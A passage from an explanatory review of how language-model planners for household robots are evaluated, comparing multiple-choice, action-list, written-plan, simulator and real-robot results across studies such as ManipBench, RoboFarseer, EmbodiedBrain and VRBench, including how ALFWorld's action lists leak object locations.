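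Performance on the basic tasks fell by 15 to 26 points from M2 to M3. Both have 32 action types, so the length of the action list can't be the cause. M3 changes the actions, since the robot can no longer jump to furniture, but it also removes the furniture names and labelled boxes, so the planner has to locate each object in the image itself. M3's higher limits should have made the tasks easier, so the drop might have been larger with M2's limits.

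A cleaner test would remove only the combined actions from M1. Another test could still name every object but stop the robot from jumping to the movable ones. The difference from ordinary M1 would then measure the effect of the actions alone, although the tester would have to raise the step limit to allow for the extra steps.

### An earlier experiment with 3, 6 or 9 actions

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) changed only the action list. The agent had to reach a named object in a small grid world described in text. Only three actions were useful: turning left, turning right and going forward. The six-action list added picking up, dropping and toggling objects, and the nine-action list also had "sleep", "do nothing" and "think".

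The agent was Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, which chose actions by likelihood and learned from its successes during training. Carta and colleagues measured its average success rate over all of training, so an agent that learned faster scored higher. The length of the action list didn't affect Flan-T5's score, but agents that hadn't first learned from ordinary text scored lower with longer lists. They suggest that the language model quickly learned to discard the useless actions.

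The experiment is limited evidence about longer lists because it had only two runs per condition, at most nine actions, and extra actions, such as "sleep", that never helped with the task. In a kitchen with 298 actions, many of the actions that are wrong at one step will be right a few steps later.

### Lists of currently allowed commands

Some text-based simulators go further and list only the actions whose preconditions hold. *TextWorldExpress* (2022) calls this the "valid-action handicap" and gives the example of a kitchen agent that sees "dice the carrot" only when it has a carrot and a knife.

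Giving the agent a list of allowed actions is still common in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. The prompt in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), for instance, lists every currently allowed action at each step and instructs the agent to choose one.

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the action list helps by running the same models with and without it. Without the list, the prompt gave the format for actions but not the possible actions. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and three versions they had trained with different rewards. They rewarded the first for predicting what it would observe after an action, the second for matching an observation from an unrelated moment, and the third at random.

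| Training | Success with the list | Success without it | Failed actions with the list | Failed actions without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 0.02% | 63% | 98% |
| Correct observations | 37.3% | 9.0% | 19% | 65% |
| Unrelated observations | 34.6% | 14.5% | 14% | 50% |
| Random rewards | 30.4% | 14.3% | 20% | 56% |

Given 64 attempts at each task, the untrained model solved 1% of tasks at least once without the action list and 56% with it.

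The failures include actions in the wrong format as well as impossible ones, so some may have been sensible actions phrased in a way the simulator couldn't read. They therefore don't show that the model lacked knowledge of kitchens. Phrasing probably also explains the failures when the model was given the list. Every listed action was possible, so the untrained model must often have written something that wasn't on the list or that the simulator couldn't interpret.

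The list also changed which training method looked best. The model trained on correct observations came first with the list and last of the three without it. A developer who tested only with the list would choose that model, even for a robot that has to write its own actions.

Listing the available actions also helped in a text-only test outside robotics, though by less. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a language model learning tic-tac-toe earned an average reward of 0.75 when its prompt listed the legal moves and 0.45 when it didn't.

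### When the list reveals where the bowl is

A list of allowed actions can also reveal where objects are. When an ALFWorld agent reaches cabinet 4, "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears among its options only if the bowl is there. The agent can therefore find the bowl without reading the cabinet's description.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, wrote a simple script to exploit this. To find a bowl, the script visits the places where bowls were most common in the training games and checks the list at each stop for an option to take one. It then follows a fixed routine for the type of task, such as taking the bowl, cleaning it and putting it away. The script solved all 134 test games in homes that weren't in the training set. ALFWorld's hand-written expert, which can access hidden information about the game, solved 90.3%.

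They then altered the games in two ways. In one, they removed every observation from the prompt and kept the true action list. In the other, they added decoys, so that the list included taking the target object at every stop, even where it was absent. The two trained models in the table learned ALFWorld through a trial-and-error method called GiGPO.

| | Normal game | No observations | Decoys on the list | Both changes |
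|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that reads the list | 100% | – | 18.7% | – |
| Script that reads the observations | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not trained on the game | 18.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 8.2% |
| Trained 1.5B model | 79.1% | 52.2% | 61.2% | 25.4% |
| Trained 7B model | 91.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 23.9% |

The trained 7B model normally solved 91.8% of the games. Removing the observations lowered its score by 17 points, to about three-quarters, and adding decoys to the action list lowered it by 8, but doing both lowered it by 68. The model could largely make up for losing either the observations or the decoy-free list by using the other, so we can't tell from its normal score which one it was using.

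Chen and Chen edited either the observation or the action list at fixed points in the games and measured how far the model's choice moved in response, on a scale where 0 means the edit had no effect and 1 means the choice followed it completely. The 7B model scored 0.50 for changes to the observation and 0.25 for changes to the list. The 1.5B model relied more on the list, scoring 0.24 for the observation and 0.44 for the list.

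The models' training included no decoys or missing observations, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the lost points. Chen and Chen suggest training another agent on altered games to separate the two explanations. The script's results don't have this problem, because the script reads only the list and still wins every normal game.

Limits on which actions are allowed can also help an agent recover when an action fails. In a further test, 30% of attempts to handle objects had no effect. The trained 7B model immediately repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases, but it still solved 87.3% of the games. It usually reacted to the failure later, when the next action it needed wasn't allowed, and took an average of 7.4 extra steps per game.

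## From single choices to finished tasks

A planner that picks the right action 95% of the time can still fail at many household tasks, because most of them take several actions. If a task needs *n* correct choices in a row, each choice has probability *p* of being right, and errors are independent, then

chance of finishing = pⁿ

A planner that has a 95% chance of choosing the best action at each step has a 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, chance of getting all ten choices in a task right, if the choices are independent. At 90% per choice, the chance falls to 35%, so a difference of 5 percentage points per choice becomes 25 points over the whole task.

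This multiplication also appears in test results. In *ManipBench*, Zhao, Raval and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models where a robot's gripper should go. In some questions, the model first picks the point where the gripper should grasp an object, then the part of the image where the gripper should end up. The table shows results on questions made from Bridge, a collection of robot recordings.

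| Model | Right grasp point | Right destination | Product of the two | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-78B | 87.6% | 62.4% | 54.7% | 54.1% |
| o1 | 83.6% | 55.9% | 46.7% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.3% | 43.1% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 39.5% | 31.0% | 30.9% |

For every model, the share of questions with both parts right is within one percentage point of the product of the shares with each part right, as expected if errors on the two parts are independent.

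Answering these questions is still easier than acting alone, because a planner acting alone has to continue from whatever it did before. When Zhao and colleagues ask for the destination, they tell the model the correct grasp point, even if it has just chosen a different one. Similarly, next-action questions made from recordings always show a history that worked.

### Recovery and unfamiliar situations

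The formula assumes that one mistake ruins the task, which is often too strict. In the soup kitchen, a robot that takes the bowl too early can set it down and carry on. Simulators usually allow some mistakes. UniETP, for instance, ends a run only after a set number of steps or failed actions.

Suppose a task needs ten correct actions, the planner is allowed twelve, and each mistake only wastes one action. Whether the planner finishes the task then depends on how well it chooses after its first mistake.

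| Assumption | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Any mistake ends the task | 60% |
| Two mistakes allowed, accuracy stays at 95% | 98% |
| Two mistakes allowed, accuracy falls to 50% after the first | 67% |

Allowing two mistakes almost guarantees success if the planner keeps choosing the best action 95% of the time after making one. If the first mistake leads to situations the planner handles badly, most of that benefit disappears.

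Questions made from successful recordings can't detect such a fall in accuracy. A recording of a competent one-armed robot would never show it facing a closed microwave with the bowl in its hand, so the test would include no question about what to do next in that situation.

A planner can also reach unfamiliar situations without making a mistake, for example by doing the steps in a valid order that nobody used in the recordings. If it is less accurate in those situations, it is less likely to finish the task.

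Errors may also be concentrated in a few tasks, which raises the number of finished tasks for a given accuracy. Suppose a planner makes every choice correctly on nine tasks out of ten and half of them correctly on the tenth. Its accuracy is 95%, but it finishes 90% of the tasks without a mistake. Selection accuracy and the number of steps therefore aren't enough to determine the success rate.

### Choosing points for a real robot arm

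*ManipBench* also provides the best direct evidence that choices predict performance. The benchmark has 12,617 multiple-choice questions about grasping, placing, pushing and handling fabric. Zhao and colleagues tested 33 models on these questions, then had eight of the models guide a real robot arm through seven new tasks, with three attempts at each.

The next table compares the robot results with each model's average over the ten types of fabric question.

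| Model | Fabric questions | Successful attempts out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 18 |
| o1 | 74.2% | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 14 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 60.5% | 12 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 49.8% | 8 or 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.9% | 5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 43.7% | 5 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 40.8% (eight types) | 2 |

Across all the questions, the Pearson correlation between question scores and robot success was 0.889, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 0.850.

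The total for InternVL2.5-26B is uncertain because its results for the seven tasks add up to 11, but the paper prints 8, including in the August 2025 version. Zhao and colleagues apparently used 8, because that total reproduces their published correlation of 0.950 for the fabric questions, while 11 would give 0.92. The model ranks fifth with either total.

The small number of models is a bigger limitation. With eight models, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.889 runs from about 0.49 to 0.98. Twenty-one attempts per model are also too few to distinguish models with similar results, such as o1 (15 successes) and GPT-4o (14).

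The correlation also varied with the type of question, and was only 0.27 for questions about sweeping an object with a tool. It may have been so high for fabric questions because four of the seven robot tasks involved cloth. A tester who wants to predict performance at a particular job should probably choose questions that resemble that job.

In the robot experiment, the models again chose from prepared options. A program found the objects, marked possible grasp points on the camera image and divided the workspace into a grid of 28 tiles. The model picked a point and a tile, and the robot carried out the movement. The experiment therefore shows that performance on one selection task predicts performance on another where the choices have physical consequences.

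Each task also needed just one pick and one placement, so models had no later step in which to recover from a bad choice and no long sequence to complete after a good one. The strong correlation is good evidence for using such questions to compare models on single movements, but it doesn't show whether the same ranking would hold for tasks with many steps, such as making tea.

### Picking a plan and writing one

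A planner that does well on multiple-choice questions may do badly when it has to write the whole plan. *Reinforced Embodied Planning with Verifiable Reward for Real-World Robotic Manipulation* (Bo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests both abilities on tasks from the same collection, LEAP-L. The researchers built the collection's long tasks by joining recordings of short skills that people had demonstrated with a gripper.

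Their own planner, RoboFarseer, has 7 billion parameters. They trained it with REVER, a method that rewards a model for writing plans that match a reference plan.

| Model | Multiple choice | Score for a whole written plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.9% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.1% | near 0% |
| RoboFarseer | 59.3% | 76% |
| RoboBrain2-32B | 36.8% | 26% |

Gemini scored almost 8 percentage points higher than RoboFarseer on the multiple-choice questions but 52 points lower on written plans. Anyone choosing a planner by its multiple-choice score would pick the wrong model for a robot that needs written plans in this format.

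Format explains some of the difference. The prompt required every step to match a template, such as "Put [object] into [location]". According to Bo and colleagues, Claude scored near zero because its plans didn't follow these templates. On a companion set of tasks, adding two worked examples to the prompt improved the other models' plans, so wording may have lowered Gemini's and RoboBrain's scores too. Bo and colleagues don't report how many points the models lost to format, so it is unclear how much of Gemini's low score reflects poor planning rather than good steps in the wrong words.

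The distinction matters to a developer, who could fix the wording by converting each step automatically, as in the early VirtualHome experiment, but it may not matter for an existing robot, because a controller can't use a step it can't parse.

The way the plans were scored also favoured RoboFarseer. A program pairs the steps of the written plan with those of the reference plan so that their total similarity is as high as possible, then calculates

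plan score = total similarity of the paired steps / number of steps in the longer plan

A matching verb is worth 0.3 and a matching object 0.7. Bo and colleagues used the same calculation to reward RoboFarseer during training, on other tasks from the same collection, while the other models were not trained this way.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a plan will work. If the correct step is "open the microwave", "close the microwave" would still earn 0.7 because the object is right. The published formula also doesn't account for the order of the steps. In the soup kitchen, a plan with the right five steps would get full marks even if taking the bowl came first, which would make the plan impossible to carry out.

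Bo and colleagues also ran RoboFarseer on a real robot arm, with ten instructions and ten attempts at each. RoboFarseer wrote a plan and then checked five times a second whether the current step was complete. If a step took too long, it wrote a new plan from the current situation, which gave the robot a chance to recover.

The robot finished 76 of the 100 attempts. With the same kind of controller but no planner, it finished 11. Planning clearly helped on these tasks, but RoboFarseer was the only planner used on the robot, so this comparison can't show whether a planner with a higher multiple-choice score would have done even better.

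The results also show that failed steps can be concentrated in a few attempts. When told to make tea and cover the cup, the robot completed 61% of the steps. If each of the task's four stages had an independent 61% chance of success, the robot would finish only 14% of attempts, but it finished 50%. One early failure often prevented several later steps, so a large share of the failed steps came from the same attempts.

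Bo and colleagues sorted the failed attempts by cause. The published shares add up to only 90%, so they are approximate.

| Cause of failure | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The controller couldn't make the movement | 43.6% |
| The planner misjudged an object's state or position | 26.9% |
| The planner broke the task into the wrong steps | 16.2% |
| Other, such as unreadable output | 3.3% |

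About one failure in six came from choosing the wrong steps. If that share is right, perfect choices would have raised the number of finished attempts from 76 to about 80. Also removing the planner's perception errors would have raised it to about 86, assuming nothing else went wrong in those attempts.

### Question scores and simulator scores

*EmbodiedBrain* (2025), by the ZTE NebulaBrain Team, makes a more direct comparison by testing the same six models, including two of the team's own, on both fixed questions and tasks in a simulator. The questions come from the two EgoPlan benchmarks, and the tasks are 99 household tasks in AI2-THOR. For each task, the model writes a plan from an instruction and images of the scene, and a program translates the plan into actions and runs them.

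The team also scored written plans on a separate set of tasks by comparing them with reference plans.

| Model | EgoPlan-Bench | EgoPlan-Bench2 | Match with reference plans | Simulator tasks finished, out of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBrain 2.0 7B | 36.7% | 33.5% | 68.3 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 41.3% | 38.6% | 30.0 | 23 |
| EmbodiedBrain 7B | 49.1% | 49.6% | 85.8 | 31 |
| RoboBrain 2.0 32B | 46.8% | 50.0% | 75.9 | 24 |
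| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 51.1% | 49.8% | 28.3 | 25 |
| EmbodiedBrain 32B | 54.7% | 57.1% | 90.5 | 46 |

The models that ranked first and last on the questions also ranked first and last in the simulator. Across the six models, the correlation between simulator success and either EgoPlan score is about 0.76. With so few models, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.97.

Individual comparisons are less encouraging. Qwen2.5-VL 32B scored about 10 points higher than the 7B version on both EgoPlan benchmarks but finished only two more tasks. Three models that scored within half a point of each other on EgoPlan-Bench2 finished 24, 25 and 31 tasks. Chance could explain that spread, since the sampling error with 99 tasks is about 9 percentage points in either direction. EmbodiedBrain 32B's lead of 21 tasks over the next 32B model is too large to attribute to chance.

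The EmbodiedBrain models trained on EgoPlan-style questions and on ALFRED, a collection of household tasks in the same simulator. Practice in each format could have raised the two scores separately, even if better choices didn't lead to more finished tasks.

Matching a reference plan predicted task completion less well when comparing the other two families. RoboBrain's plans matched the references more than twice as well as Qwen's at both sizes, but RoboBrain finished slightly fewer tasks. Asking for a written plan doesn't by itself make an offline test more realistic, because that also depends on how the tester scores the plan.

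In the simulator test, the model writes the plan before any action is carried out, so the test isn't closed-loop as defined here and can't measure how well a planner recovers from a failed action.

### Offline tests and closed-loop tests in 2026

*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) surveys 160 benchmarks. It counts 43 that score predictions or generated output without running a task, and only four that link such scores with closed-loop success.

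Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *VRBench*, report one of the closest matches. In their offline test, a vision-language model receives three camera views of a scene and writes the full path of a robot's gripper, including where it should open and close, instead of answering a multiple-choice question. A program then checks whether the path would complete each stage of the task, whether the arm could follow it and whether the arm would hit anything.

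The scoring accounts for how errors build up. If the path fails to complete a stage, every later stage that depends on it scores zero. For example, a model that correctly chooses to move a pan to the sink gets no credit if the gripper never grasped the pan. It would get credit for choosing the correct destination if each question were scored separately.

Six of the models also controlled a robot in a simulator, all using the same low-level controller. They ranked in the same order as in the offline test (Spearman correlation 1.00, Pearson correlation 0.93). A random ranking of six models would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching. The offline test also cut the cost of using the models by 98% and the total time per task by 90%.

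But the offline scores were much less useful for predicting individual tasks. When one model succeeded at a task and another failed, the successful model had the higher offline score for that task only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A small advantage on each task can add up to a reliable ranking over many tasks. A developer could therefore use VRBench to choose a model, but should not use it to decide which household jobs are safe to give the robot.

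The relationship can disappear when the questions differ more from the robot's job. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) found a correlation of −0.154 between eight vision-language models' scores on questions about images and their success as robot controllers after further training. The models came from *VLM4VLA* (2026), which also compared general ability with robot performance, using three simulators.

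This result is weak evidence about planners, because the models had to produce movements themselves, and training had changed them since they answered the questions. Eight models are also too few to rule out a moderate positive correlation. Still, the result shows why a developer shouldn't substitute a general test of image understanding for a test of the robot's actual job.

In *Embodied-BenchForge*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one automated system to build both kinds of test: six sets of questions about recorded observations, and 220 tasks to carry out in AI2-THOR. They report a substantial gap between answering the questions and completing the tasks, but the questions also cover cars, drones and four-legged robots, so some of the gap may come from this difference in subject matter. A stronger test would use questions about the same rooms and decisions that the planner later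 faces when it acts.

### Tasks finished by poor choices

A planner can finish a task despite choosing poorly, and a success rate would count that run the same as an efficient one. In one example from *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, a simulated robot wandered through several rooms and took 367 steps to reach a toilet. When the testers gave it an extra place to visit first, it reached the toilet in 113 steps.

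The testers found this without knowing the shortest route. They used metamorphic testing, which changes a task in a way that should not improve the result, then compares the two runs. If *C* is the number of steps, they report a non-optimal decision when

C(changed task) < C(original task)

The route with the extra stop also reaches the toilet, so it was available in the original task. It was shorter than the original route, so the original route can't have been the best one.

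The same method would work for the soup task. Suppose a planner picks up the bowl first and heats the soup in seven actions. The tester then repeats the task but requires the planner to open the microwave before touching the bowl, and the planner finishes in five. Those five actions would also have completed the original task, so the tester can tell, without knowing the best plan, that the planner's regret was at least two actions the first time.

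The study applied four kinds of change to robots searching for objects in AI2-THOR. The planners were models trained specifically for this simulator, not general language models. The table shows how often three of the four planners did better after each change.

| Change to the task | DINOv2 | SigLIP | SigLIP-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head for a different object during the first quarter of the run | 24% | 27% | 33% |
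| Replace one action halfway through | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| Narrow the camera's field of view | 33% | 37% | 41% |
| Change the materials or lighting | 34% | 41% | 37% |

The rate averaged 31.9% across all four planners and all four changes. The testers raised it by 4.3 percentage points by selecting the changes that differed most from the original task. For a detour, they chose the stopping point furthest from the original route.

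The testers called a case severe if the changed run was more than 20% shorter, and severe cases were generally more common than mild ones. In one severe case, dimmer lighting cut the search for a bed from 149 steps to 44, apparently because the bed stood out better from the background. In brighter light, the robot had failed to notice the bed when it first entered the room.

That example shows a weakness in the planner's vision more than in its reasoning. A developer can't tell the two apart from the step count alone, and still has to examine the runs to decide what to fix.

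A shorter second run also doesn't prove that the first choice was unreasonable. A robot that doesn't know where the toilet is may sensibly search the nearest room first and be unlucky. In the second run, the detour may happen to take it past the right door.

Chance can have a similar effect if the planner acts partly at random. Two runs of the same task would then differ in length, and the second would often be shorter. Running the unchanged task several times would show how many apparent violations to expect from chance alone.

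The method misses other mistakes. If the planner takes the bowl too early in both versions of the soup task, both runs take seven actions and the comparison detects no mistake. The comparison also excludes tasks the robot fails, because it requires the robot to finish both runs. A planner with few violations may be efficient, or it may waste the same steps every time.
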